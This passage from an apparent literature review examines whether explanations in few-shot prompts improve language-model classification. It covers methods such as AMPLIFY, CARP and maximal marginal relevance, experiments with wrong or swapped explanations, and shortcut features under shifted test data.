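### Length and copying

Four of the researchers on the paper by He and colleagues rated 100 model-written and 100 human-written explanations on a scale from 1 to 5, and three of the four preferred the model's. GPT-3.5-turbo had generated some of the model-written explanations from a prompt with one sample explanation per label, and others from the instruction alone.

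Explanations that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the instruction alone led to lower accuracy than human-written ones for four of the five tested models, by nearly 10 points for Llama 2 70B. When GPT-3.5-turbo was itself the tested model, accuracy was the same with both. He and colleagues noticed that these explanations were longer than those written after samples, and that the tested models then reasoned inconsistently and gave wrong labels. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo for shorter explanations, still without samples, which averaged 27 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over twelve test sets, ten of which have shifted test data.

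| Explanations in the prompt | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | Vicuna 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 53.5 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, instruction only | 46.4 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, instruction only, short | 56.2 | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, one sample per label | 57.1 | 65.5 | 65.4 |

Asking only for short explanations gave better results than the human explanations with all three models. It also produced more than half of the gain from samples: 9.8 of 10.7 points for Mistral, 4.2 of 7.4 for Zephyr and 4.6 of 6.6 for Vicuna. He et al. give Vicuna's score with explanations written after samples as 62.1 in one place and 65.4 in another. The higher score matches their results on the separate test sets. If the lower one were right, the short explanations would have beaten the ones written after samples.

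A sample explanation may help mainly by showing the generator how much to write. But Dhaini and colleagues found no clear relation between the length of explanations and their usefulness. On e-SNLI, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged 23 words and o3-mini's 27, yet prompts with o3-mini's explanations scored 9 points lower.

The prompt used to generate the explanations for this dataset may be part of the reason. It asked for exactly one sentence connecting the premise to the hypothesis and forbade any hint of the label. Such a sentence could easily read like an argument for entailment, whatever the label. The human explanations, which did better, did not have to follow that rule.

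Human explanations cause a different problem because models copy their habit of repeating the input. He et al. examined this on NaN, a set of inference items about negation. They used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, to measure the overlap between each test input and the model's reasoning about it. The overlap was higher when the prompt contained human explanations than when it contained model-written ones. For example, one item had the premise that not all people have had the opportunities you have had, and the hypothesis that some people have not had them. With human explanations in the prompt, Zephyr wrote the whole premise after "If" and the whole hypothesis after "then".

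Less copying does not necessarily mean better reasoning. When the prompt contained model-written explanations, Zephyr wrote about the same pair that the hypothesis follows directly from the premise and that the label is entailment. This gives no reason either, but it names the relation between the sentences, which the label has to express, and that may be what helps.

Seven raters also judged 280 pieces of reasoning that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote when prompted with model-written explanations, and were satisfied with 86% of them. The sample contained only items with a correct label, and one of the raters' main complaints was still that the reasoning restated the input.

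### Lists of important words

An explanation can also be a list of words that matter for the label. There are standard methods for computing which input words influenced a model's output, but they need access to the inside of the model and were too expensive for models the size of GPT-3. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, therefore computed the words on a small helper model and gave them to the large one. Their method, AMPLIFY, has four steps:

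1. Take a small model such as GPT-2 or BERT, with a little over 100 million parameters, and if possible train it on the task.
2. Run the large model on labelled items that are not part of the test and keep those it gets wrong. Rank them by how confidently the small model gets them wrong, and use the top ones as examples.
3. For each example, score every input word by how strongly it pushes the small model towards the correct label, and keep the five highest.
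4. Put the words into a fixed sentence stating that they "are important clues to predict" the correct label.

The ranking in step 2 uses the difference between two of the small model's probabilities:

m(x) = p(wrong label | x) − p(correct label | x)

An item to which the small model gives 0.9 for the wrong label and 0.1 for the correct one has a score of 0.8. In step 3, the default score of a token is

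sᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i inside the small model, and f is the model's score for the correct label. The derivative measures how much f would change if xᵢ changed slightly. A word made of several tokens gets their average. For a film review that praises a great story and amazing visuals, the method should pick out "great" and "amazing".

On seven tasks, AMPLIFY raised GPT-3's average accuracy from 56.8% with label-only prompts to 67.2%, and GPT-3.5's from 60.8% to 72.7%. Prompts with human-written explanations averaged only 58.0% and 62.9%. Some of the individual results are based on very few test items. GPT-3.5's accuracy on SNARKS rose from 75.0% to 91.6%, but every SNARKS score in the paper is a multiple of 1/36, so the test set probably had 36 items and the gain was six more correct answers.

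More of the improvement came from the choice of examples than from the lists of words, as Krishna and colleagues found when they changed step 2. Average accuracy, in percent:

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Word lists, random examples | 59.3 | 62.0 |
| Word lists, examples with the most faithful lists | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| Word lists, least confident errors | 65.4 | 69.8 |
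| Word lists, most confident errors | 67.2 | 72.7 |

With random examples, the word lists add 2.5 points for GPT-3 and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. These examples were probably ordinary items and not errors, because they did worse than both the most and the least confident errors, which would be odd if all three came from the same pool. The label-only prompts followed earlier work and presumably used different examples, so it is unclear how well the chosen errors would have done with labels alone.

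Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Self-AMPLIFY*, removed the helper model and computed word scores on the language model itself, which is small enough for this at 7 billion parameters. To choose examples, they gave the model each candidate input followed by "The answer is" and checked whether the next token was the correct label. They then took the examples either from the inputs the model got right or from those it got wrong.

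The correct label of each example is explained in one of four ways. DeepLift traces the label's score back through the network to the input words. KernelShap changes the input in many ways and estimates each word's contribution. The other two methods ask the model either to name the most important words or to write an explanation in a few steps. KernelShap needs many runs of the model, and DeepLift needs access to the model's internals. Asking the model takes little computation, but it does not always keep to the requested format.

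The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five datasets and both ways of choosing examples. All the methods used the same examples, so the label-only baseline is fairer than the one in AMPLIFY.

| Model | Label-only | Auto-CoT | AMPLIFY | Own words (DeepLift) | Own steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 65.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 50.8 | 56.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

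Each figure comes from a single run, and the baseline is suspiciously weak in places. With labels only, Mistral scored 36.8% and 31.6% on Causal Judgment, where guessing gives 50%. Part of the improvement comes from fixing whatever caused these low scores.

The AMPLIFY results in this experiment also raise doubts about whether the choice of words matters. The helper, a BERT model, got 20.9% right on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five answer options would get 20%. Its word lists still raised Zephyr's accuracy on that dataset by 8 points with one set of examples and by 12 with the other.

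Bhan and colleagues tested whether the choice of words matters by putting random words into the explanations. Over ten runs, Mistral averaged 54.6% with random words and 57.5% to 57.7% with words from DeepLift, KernelShap or the model's own list. The selected words therefore raised the average by about 3 points, and the selection method made almost no difference. The experiment had no label-only condition, so it does not show whether random words helped or hurt compared with labels alone.

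Gemma 7B gained about as much from explanations as Mistral and Zephyr did, but the 2-billion-parameter Gemma gained almost nothing on average. Step-by-step explanations have also done poorly in later work. Dhaini and colleagues used them as the models' own explanations, and they mostly did worse than labels alone. On SNARKS, Bhan and colleagues found that Mistral rose from 36.1% to 72.2% when the examples were earlier errors. Dhaini and colleagues also used errors as examples, with a later version of Mistral, and it rose only from 46.4% to 47.7%.

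### Clues first, then reasoning

*Text Classification via Large Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces CARP (Clue And Reasoning Prompting). The model first lists clues such as keywords, tone and references, then writes out its reasoning from them to a label, so that it can take account of things like negation and irony.

For every labelled training item, text-davinci-003 is given the input and the correct label and lists clues in at most 15 words. It is then given the clues as well and writes a short piece of reasoning. Sun and colleagues also train RoBERTa, a small classifier, on the same data. For each test input, they retrieve the 16 training items that RoBERTa represents most similarly and put them in the prompt with their clues, reasoning and labels, the closest one last. Preparation takes two model calls per training item, because any item might be retrieved, plus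 the training of the classifier.

CARP was tested on two film-review datasets and three news-topic datasets. The table gives its average accuracy in percent for three ways of choosing the 16 examples.

| Examples | Label-only | CARP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.3 | 95.0 | 3.8 |
| Similar in general meaning | 92.8 | 95.2 | 2.4 |
| Similar according to the trained RoBERTa | 94.1 | 96.0 | 1.9 |

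The 92.8 is the mean of the five listed scores. Sun and colleagues report an average of 94.05, which does not match those scores. The explanations add less when the examples are closer to the test input, so retrieval and explanations seem to supply some of the same information. CARP's retrieval model, RoBERTa, scored 95.4% alone, and CARP improves on that by 0.6 points, or by 1.0 with a weighted vote over several runs.

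Sun and colleagues also tested examples without the clues, the reasoning or both. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, accuracy was 94.0% with labels only, 95.7% with clues only, 95.5% with reasoning only and 96.8% with both. On R8, a set of news articles in eight topics, the figures were 95.6%, 97.8%, 95.3% and 98.3%. Most of the gain on R8 came from the keywords given as clues, since a word like "wheat" is nearly enough to identify the topic, and the reasoning helped only in combination with them.

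One of their sample prompts shows how knowing the label can distort the clues. The review reads "noyce films it more as a shocking history lesson than as drama", and its label is positive. The clues list "more", "shocking", "history lesson" and "drama" as positive words, and the reasoning again treats "shocking" and "drama" as signs of positive sentiment, although the reviewer is saying that the film has little drama. If the label had been negative, the same four words could have been listed as negative clues.

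### Choosing by faithfulness

An experimenter can also generate many explanations and keep the best. One criterion is faithfulness, how far an explanation reflects what determined the model's answer. Dhaini and colleagues scored each model's own explanations with two automatic measures and built prompts from the six highest-scoring ones.

One measure combines three tests. First, the model writes questions based on the explanation and then tries to answer them from it. Second, it rewrites the explanation to support another label, which tests whether its answer changes. Third, it names the most important words, and the experimenters delete them to test whether it detects that information is missing. Together, the three tests take a dozen or more model calls per explanation.

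The other measure, an edit test, has three steps. The model answers the question given the explanation, changes the explanation as little as possible to support another label, and answers again. The explanation counts as faithful if the answer switches to the new label. Both measures largely test whether a model follows an explanation it is reading, rather than whether the explanation describes how the model reached its original answer.

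Compared with random choice, choosing explanations by the composite raised accuracy by an average of 1.0 points across the six datasets and four models, and choosing by the edit test raised it by 0.9. Both gains are fragile. The composite's gain comes entirely from Llama 3.3 70B on GSM8K, where accuracy rose by 35 points. Without that result, the average change would be about −0.5 points. On GSM8K, the edit test raised the same model's accuracy by 37 points and lowered Mistral 7B's by 40.

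The five datasets other than GSM8K give a clearer picture, because Dhaini and colleagues also ran the chosen examples there without their explanations. Average accuracy, in percent:

| Choice of examples | Labels only | With the model's own explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 70.9 |
| Most faithful, composite | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| Most faithful, edit test | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Least faithful, composite | – | 67.7 |
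| Least faithful, edit test | – | 73.7 |

Choosing the examples with the most faithful explanations raised the score of label-only prompts by about 2 points, even though those prompts contain no explanations. This selection method seems to pick items that make good examples for some other reason. The explanations that were least faithful according to the edit test gave the highest score overall.

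The two measures disagreed on 50.4% of the explanations, about as often as two independent coin tosses would. At least one of them must be a poor measure of faithfulness, and possibly both are. The results of Krishna and colleagues also suggest this, since choosing by faithfulness did no better in their table than choosing the small model's least confident errors.

### Choosing examples that complement each other

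All the methods above judge examples one at a time. Ye and colleagues asked whether examples can complement each other. In a toy task, the model had to take the last letters of two words and join them. One group of explanations left out the letters and another left out the joining. InstructGPT got 21.5% right with the first group, 68.0% with the second, and 82.0% with half from each group. The effect was much smaller on real arithmetic problems that need both addition and multiplication, where text-davinci-002 scored 50.3% with addition-only examples, 50.1% with multiplication-only examples, and 52.0% with a mixture.

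To build such sets automatically, they used maximal marginal relevance, a rule from document search that avoids filling a page of results with near-duplicates. It adds examples one by one. If T is the set chosen so far, the next example is the candidate xⱼ outside T that maximises

λ · S(x, xⱼ) − (1 − λ) · max S(xⱼ, xᵢ) over all xᵢ in T

Here x is the test input, S is a measure of similarity, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The left-hand term rewards similarity to the test input, and the right-hand term penalises similarity to the closest example already in the set. With λ = 1 the rule picks the nearest neighbours.

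Suppose there are four candidates, A to D, and the prompt has room for three. Candidate A is the most similar to the test input, at 0.90, so it goes in first. The scores for the second place are then:

| Candidate | Similarity to test input | Similarity to A | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.035 | 0.514 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.460 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.260 |

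With λ = 0.5, C is chosen second because B is nearly a copy of A. Suppose the similarity of C is 0.55 to B and 0.25 to D. The scores of B and D then stay the same in the next round, so D is chosen third. The final set is A, C and D, whereas nearest-neighbour selection would have chosen A, B and C. With λ = 0.8, B is chosen second. The example also shows a weakness of the rule, since D has little to do with the test input and is chosen only because it is different from the examples already chosen.

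The similarity S compares only inputs, because the test input has no explanation to compare. Ye and colleagues therefore use variety among the inputs as a stand-in for variety in the reasoning. The rule needs n² + mn comparisons for n candidates and m test inputs, or about 518,000 for their pool of 512 candidates and, say, 500 test inputs. They estimated that 250,000 comparisons with GPT-3 would have cost $500 at 2022 prices. BERTScore, which compares texts with a small model, is much cheaper.

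The table gives the accuracy of text-davinci-002 in percent with eight explained examples, where a large language model measured the similarity.

| Choice of examples | e-SNLI | ECQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.1 | 71.9 | 48.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.9 | 74.3 | 52.0 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | 83.7 | 75.3 | 52.8 |

Ye and colleagues report a gain of 8.5 points over random examples on e-SNLI, but nearest neighbours did just as well, so similarity to the test input explains all of the gain. Variety added 1.0 points on ECQA and 0.8 on GSM8K. It added more when BERTScore measured the similarity and code-davinci-002 was the tested model: 2.2 points over nearest neighbours on both e-SNLI and ECQA, and 1.5 on GSM8K. λ values around 0.5 or 0.6 worked best.

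These results are from 2022 models, and every prompt in the comparison contained explanations. The 8.5-point difference could therefore come from the neighbours' explanations or from their labels alone. On some tasks, a vote among those labels is nearly enough to classify an input.

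## Content or form: tests with wrong, swapped and incomplete explanations

Even when an explained prompt clearly beats a label-only prompt, the model may not be using the information in the explanations. Under the content hypothesis, the model takes something useful from each explanation, such as the step that leads from the input to the label, and applies it to the test input. Under the form hypothesis, the model only imitates the pattern of the explanations. Each example has a few sentences before its label, so the model writes a few sentences too, and writing them helps it use abilities it already had.

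The hypotheses predict different results when researchers damage the explanations. If content matters, a false explanation, or one that belongs to a different example, should lose most of the gain. If only form matters, it should work about as well as the original, provided it looks similar. The share of the gain that survives is

R = [A(damaged) − A(label-only)] / [A(intact) − A(label-only)]

where A is accuracy. With 50% for labels only, 90% for intact explanations and 80% for damaged ones, R is 0.75, which favours form. An R near 0 favours content. R is negative when damaged explanations do worse than none, and this is harder to interpret. The content must then have some effect, but a false explanation could mislead a model that would have learned nothing from a true one.

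### Intermediate steps and the language around them

Ye and colleagues divide an explanation into a series of intermediate results and the language around them. In one of their tasks, a coin starts heads up, two people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to decide whether it is still heads up. If Ka leaves the coin alone and Sal flips it, the intermediate results are heads, heads and tails. The language is the rest of the explanation, which names Ka and Sal and connects each action to the coin's new state.

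They damaged the explanations in five ways:

- Delete the coin's state after the first person's turn.
- Delete its state after the second person's turn.
- Replace the states with false ones, so that the coin turns tails up although Ka leaves it alone.
- Remove the language and keep only "heads, heads, tails" and the answer.
- Replace the whole explanation with one from another example.

The table gives accuracy on the coin task in percent.

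| Examples | OPT-175B | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 51.5 | 83.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 |
| Intact explanations | 94.0 | 89.5 | 100 | 100 |
| First state deleted | 71.0 | 88.0 | 61.5 | 100 |
| Second state deleted | 84.0 | 91.5 | 99.0 | 100 |
| False steps | 60.5 | 86.0 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Steps without language | 59.5 | 86.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Explanations from other examples | 52.5 | 54.5 | 67.0 | 69.0 |

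Every score is a multiple of half a point, so the test probably had 200 items. In that case a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

With labels only, OPT performed at chance level on this yes-or-no task. Intact explanations raised its accuracy by 42.5 points. False steps kept 9.0 points of this gain (R = 0.21), steps without language kept 8.0 (R = 0.19), and explanations from other examples kept 1.0 (R = 0.02). The content hypothesis fits these results well. Deleting the second state reduced the gain least (R = 0.76), probably because that state can be inferred from the answer that follows.

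Even a correct explanation did not always help OPT. Earlier researchers' explanations for this task count the flips and check whether the number is odd. OPT scored 61.0% with these, so Ye and colleagues rewrote them to follow the coin from person to person, which produced the 94.0%. The accuracy gap between the two correct explanations is as large as the gap between correct and false steps. If OPT had needed only some text before the answer, both versions should have worked.

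text-davinci-002 scored 99% or 100% on the coin task in every condition but one. It did so even without explanations, so the task cannot show why explanations help this model. But explanations from other examples lowered its accuracy by 30 points. The task of joining last letters is more informative. There text-davinci-002 scored 16.0% with labels only and 100% with intact explanations. It also scored 99.5% with false letters and 100% without the language, but only 13.0% with explanations from other examples.

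For this model, the explanations therefore had to be about the example they accompanied, but they did not have to be true. An explanation that gives "y" as the last letter of "Bill" still shows which operation to perform on which word. Once the prompt made the task clear, text-davinci-002 could evidently find the last letter by itself.

The model did worse on grade-school arithmetic, and damaging the explanations reduced its accuracy more there. Accuracy was 57.5% with intact explanations, 45.5% with the language removed, 34.5% with explanations taken from other examples, and 27.5% to 29.5% with steps deleted. Explanations with false steps gave 16.5%, below the 26.5% from prompts with only labels.

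In the samples that Ye and colleagues print for the letter and arithmetic tasks, the false steps also lead to a false answer. For instance, one explanation gives 32 + 42 as 62, so its final answer is 27 instead of 39. The prompts therefore contained false labels as well as false explanations, and either could have lowered the model's accuracy.

### Bad reasoning with the right answer

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) wrote explanations with bad reasoning that still end in the right answer, in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. In one arithmetic problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The bad explanation subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35, and then subtracts an unexplained 6, which gives the correct 39. The table shows text-davinci-002's accuracy in percent on 800 GSM8K problems.

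| Explanations in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 15.4 |
| Intact | 48.5 |
| Bad reasoning, right answer | 39.5 |
| Parts in scrambled order | 23.1 |
| About a different problem | 11.0 |

Bad reasoning kept 73% of the gain that correct reasoning gave over the label-only baseline. Wang and colleagues report that it kept 80% to 90% of the performance, because they compare the scores without subtracting that baseline. On 196 problems, only one of the two reasoning prompts was right, and in 62 of these cases it was the prompt with bad reasoning.

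The model also did not copy the bad reasoning. When its answer was right, the steps it wrote were valid in almost every case. This is strong evidence for the form hypothesis, since the examples contained no valid steps to learn from. But form here includes more than the presence of some sentences. Explanations about a different problem did worse than none, and in 15 of 20 cases that Wang and colleagues read, the model's own reasoning was not about the question either. (These explanations also came with wrong answers, which may have contributed.)

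The result seems to contradict that of Ye and colleagues, who found that false steps on the same kind of problem lowered the same model's accuracy below its label-only level, but the explanations were altered differently. The arithmetic in the chocolate explanation is all correct (42 − 32 = 10, 10 + 35 = 45, 45 − 6 = 39), so a model that imitates it will still calculate properly. Ye and colleagues put false arithmetic in their explanations, which leads a model that imitates them to make mistakes, and their examples also had false answers.

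Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of tasks, some of them classification, in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*. They ran OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing code, on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the collection from which Dhaini and colleagues took SNARKS, Boolean Expressions and Causal Judgment. Each prompt had three examples, with valid explanations, illogical ones or none. For the expression "not ( ( not not True ) )", the illogical explanation shortens "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English does not allow multiple negatives, but still arrives at the correct answer, False.

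On average, illogical explanations did nearly as well as valid ones and better than labels alone. But the results differed a lot between tasks, and most of the gain from valid explanations came from algorithmic tasks. On tasks about ordinary language, valid explanations helped Codex little or even lowered its accuracy, so there was little gain for illogical explanations to preserve. The average therefore supports the form hypothesis mainly for algorithmic tasks.

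Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in at least three of the explanations that earlier researchers had used as valid. One gives 123 as the product of −61 and −3. The prompts had worked well despite the mistakes, which is some further evidence that a model doesn't need perfect explanations.

### Swapped explanations in classification

He et al. tested GPT-3.5-turbo on natural language inference. In one experiment, they shuffled the model-written explanations within the prompt so that each stood next to the wrong example. In another, they gave every example a random human explanation from the training data. Both prompts did much worse than label-only prompting. On PICD, a set of SNLI items that a simple classifier got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis, intact explanations had raised accuracy from 64.0% to 76.9%, so shuffling them must have lowered accuracy by more than 12.9 points.

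The content of an explanation clearly affects GPT-3.5-turbo's answers in this task. But a swap does more than remove useful information, as the skateboard example shows when it carries the explanation of the boy at the window:

```
Premise: A kid doing a trick on a skateboard.
Hypothesis to label: The kid eating lunch inside the cafeteria.
Explanation: The boy peers out of a window, so the boy looks out the window.
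Answer: contradiction
```

The explanation is about the wrong people and supports the wrong label. With three labels, most random swaps will create this kind of mismatch. The model learns from such a prompt that the label need not follow from the text above it, so it might write good reasoning and still give a label that does not fit. The results do not show whether the model lost the benefit of true explanations or was harmed by contradictory ones.

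Dhaini and colleagues ran a similar test on their four models and six datasets. They took the examples whose explanations had scored highest on the composite measure of faithfulness and replaced each explanation with a random one from the same dataset. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points with the models' own explanations, 6.4 with o3-mini's and 10.2 with GPT-4o-mini's. With human explanations, on ECQA and e-SNLI, it fell by 5.2 points. In another test, the explanations came from a different dataset, so a common-sense question might have an explanation from e-SNLI. Accuracy then fell by 7.5 points on average.

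Dhaini and colleagues measured these losses against the same examples with their own explanations, not against label-only prompts. The averages therefore do not show whether a mismatched explanation is better than none. A prompt that loses 10 points would still beat labels alone if the original explanations had added 20, but not if they had added nothing.

Dhaini and colleagues also ran label-only prompts with the same examples, which allows a rough answer. The swapped columns below are estimates, made by subtracting the reported losses from the accuracy with intact explanations. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four models.

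| Dataset | Label-only | GPT-4o-mini's, intact | GPT-4o-mini's, swapped | o3-mini's, intact | o3-mini's, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 80.4 | 77.0 | 64.6 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| e-SNLI | 73.7 | 74.3 | 58.1 | 72.1 | 59.3 |
| SNARKS | 61.4 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 81.6 | 75.5 |
| Boolean Expressions | 73.2 | 92.6 | 74.5 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| Causal Judgment | 62.6 | 62.6 | 54.0 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.5 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 70.6 | 65.8 |

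On SNARKS, swapped explanations kept 70% to 81% of the gain. With them, the models reached about 76% accuracy, almost the same as the 75.2% they reached with zero-shot reasoning. The swapped explanations seem to have acted mostly as a request to reason, as the form hypothesis predicts.

On e-SNLI, swapped explanations score about 15 points lower than labels alone, consistent with the result of He and colleagues, but intact explanations from these two generators barely differ from labels alone. The models were sensitive to the content of the explanations, yet correct content barely helped them. Causal Judgment shows the same pattern with smaller losses.

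On Boolean Expressions, swapped explanations kept 61% of the gain if o3-mini wrote them but only 7% if GPT-4o-mini did. Swapping also did not always damage the model's own reasoning. In one prompt that Dhaini and colleagues show, an explanation concludes that an expression is true, but the answer below it is the code for false. GPT-4o-mini still worked out the test expression correctly.

Explanations from another dataset are not always worse than swapped ones. The table gives the loss in points for each, and the same model wrote the explanations in both columns.

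| Dataset | Swapped within the dataset | From another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SNARKS | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| Boolean Expressions | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| ECQA | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| e-SNLI | 16.2 | 11.3 |
| Causal Judgment | 7.4 | 2.9 |

One possible reason is that the first three tasks need a particular kind of reasoning, such as comparing two sentences for sarcasm. A swapped explanation still shows that reasoning, but one from another dataset does not. In the other three tasks, the main risk may be an explanation that supports the wrong label, and one from another dataset is too unrelated to do that. This is speculative, and the differences on Boolean Expressions and GSM8K are small.

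Swapping explanations only among examples with the same label would separate the two kinds of damage. The skateboard pair would then get the explanation of another pair labeled as a contradiction, which has the wrong content but fits the label. If accuracy did not fall, the earlier losses would have come from explanations that did not fit their labels. Neither He and colleagues nor Dhaini and colleagues restricted their swaps in this way.

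### Differences between tasks and models

Nearly all these experiments used explanation-first prompts, so they do not separate the effect of reading explanations in the prompt from the effect of writing one before answering. Lampinen and colleagues used label-first prompts and found that real explanations helped more than matched control texts, although only their largest model benefited.

The experiments also test only behaviour, by changing the prompt and counting the right answers. None of them traces how the tokens of an explanation affect the label inside the model. Yang, Cho and Inoue's work on attention heads concerned input–label pairs. A similar study of explanations could copy the model's internal state from a run with an intact prompt into a run with a damaged one, and measure how much of the right label's probability returns. This could distinguish a model that ignores a false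 explanation from one that takes it in and then corrects for it, even if both give the same answers.

The content hypothesis fits the behavioural evidence for weaker models on tasks they cannot do unaided. OPT needed true steps, written in words, about the right example, and a procedure it could follow. The form hypothesis fits the evidence for stronger models on tasks they can already do once they know what to write. text-davinci-002 on the letter task is the clearest case, and the models Dhaini and colleagues tested on SNARKS are another.

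Damage to the explanations also matters less as models get stronger. Wang and colleagues found that none of their changes had a significant effect on Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained directly on arithmetic and question answering with written-out reasoning. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, where the model decodes a text by moving every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 did about as well when the example contained many errors as when it was correct. Neither result is about classification, however.

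Natural language inference fits this trend less well. Mismatched explanations seriously harmed the performance of GPT-3.5-turbo, and also that of the four models of Dhaini and colleagues on average, one of which has 70 billion parameters. Wrong content therefore misleads these models, but there is much less evidence that correct content teaches them anything. He and colleagues found large gains from intact explanations with GPT-3.5-turbo, but did not test whether asking the model to reason would have produced the same gains. When Honda and Oka made that comparison with GPT-4o, the explanations added nothing.

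## Explanations and surface cues: accuracy when the test data shift

A model can give the right label for a bad reason. In SNLI, the hypothesis's words are more likely to occur in the premise when the pair is an entailment, so a model that only counts shared words will often be right. Such a rule, called a shortcut, works on inputs that resemble the examples and fails on test data where shared words no longer predict the label.

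Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, searched SNLI's training pairs for shortcuts, meaning features that occur with one label more often than chance would explain, and found 3,496. The strongest by a wide margin was word overlap. When at least 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, the label tends to be entailment. The words "sleeping", "nobody" and "cat" tend to occur with contradiction. "Sleeping" probably does so because an annotator who needs a false statement about a photo of people being active can write that someone is asleep.

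The examples in a prompt usually come from the same kind of data, so they tend to fit the intended rule and several shortcuts equally well. An explanation gives the reason for a label, so it could help the model identify the intended rule.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose there are only two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment", and two rules. Under the intended rule, a pair is an entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true. Under the shortcut, it is an entailment if all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. Both rules give "not entailment" for the skateboard pair, the shortcut because "lunch" and "cafeteria" are missing from the premise. In the HANS pair, the premise says the lawyer thanked the judge and the hypothesis says the judge thanked the lawyer, so the shortcut gives "entailment" while the intended rule gives "not entailment".

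Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two rules after a model has read the examples e₁ … e_n:

P(intended | e₁ … e_n) / P(shortcut | e₁ … e_n) = P(intended) / P(shortcut) × Πᵢ P(eᵢ | intended) / P(eᵢ | shortcut)

Each example multiplies the odds of the intended rule against the shortcut by a ratio, which is the example's probability under the intended rule divided by its probability under the shortcut. A label-only example that fits both rules has a ratio of 1, so adding more of them doesn't change the odds. An example with an explanation can have a higher ratio, because someone who only counted words would be unlikely to write that a kid cannot do a trick and eat lunch at the same time.

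The table below uses invented numbers for illustration. It shows the probability of the intended rule if each explanation is three times more likely under that rule.

| Examples in the prompt | Rules start at 1 to 1 | Shortcut starts ahead by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two, labels only | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Two, explained | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Three, explained | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Eight, explained | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

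Two explanations turn even odds into 9 to 1. If the shortcut starts 20 to 1 ahead, they only bring the odds to 9 to 20, so the shortcut remains more likely. The last row overstates the effect in a real prompt, because eight explanations with the same sentence pattern are not independent evidence. The ratio can also be 1 or lower. For example, someone matching words would be just as likely to write the human explanation "The boy peers out of a window, so the boy looks out the window."

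Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, describe in-context learning in similar terms. In their account, the model infers a hypothesis h from the prompt D, covering the task, the features that matter and the kind of input to expect. Its prediction is an average over the hypotheses:

p(y | x, D) ≈ ∫ p(y | x, h) · q(h | D) dh

With two rules, the integral becomes a sum of two terms. A model that gives the intended rule a probability of 0.31 would label the HANS pair correctly with probability 0.31. It would label the skateboard pair correctly whatever probability it gave each rule, because both rules lead to the correct label.

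Qiu and colleagues found that correctly labelled examples can lower a model's accuracy. They put 32 film-review sentences in each prompt and rewrote some with a negation, so that a positive sentence became "I can't say this film is wonderful". They changed the labels to match. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell in every model family they tried, including models as recent as Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, and was sometimes lower than with no examples. The researchers suggest that the model starts to treat the reversal as part of the rule.

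### Which rule a model prefers

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured the starting preference directly. They gave two GPT-3 models 16 examples that fitted two rules equally well, such as positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, then tested them on 1,200 items where the rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. A model with no preference would follow each rule on half of the items.

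The original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 both nearly always followed sentiment when the alternative was a feature such as length or punctuation. On inference and question answering, the original GPT-3 tended to follow surface features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002, which was also trained on instructions, followed the meaning.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards one of the rules in three ways. They either added an instruction, gave each example a fixed explanation that stated the rule, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark," or replaced half of the examples with counterexamples that only the intended rule fitted. The table shows how often, in percent, the models followed the intended rule. The "standard" rule is the dataset's own label, and its rows leave out sentiment, where there was almost no room to improve.

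| Rule | Model | No steering | Instruction | Explanations | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-3 | 39.5 | 41.1 | 53.9 | 52.4 |
| Standard | text-davinci-002 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Alternative | GPT-3 | 46.9 | 44.5 | 61.2 | 65.5 |
| Alternative | text-davinci-002 | 30.5 | 54.7 | 64.3 | 51.6 |

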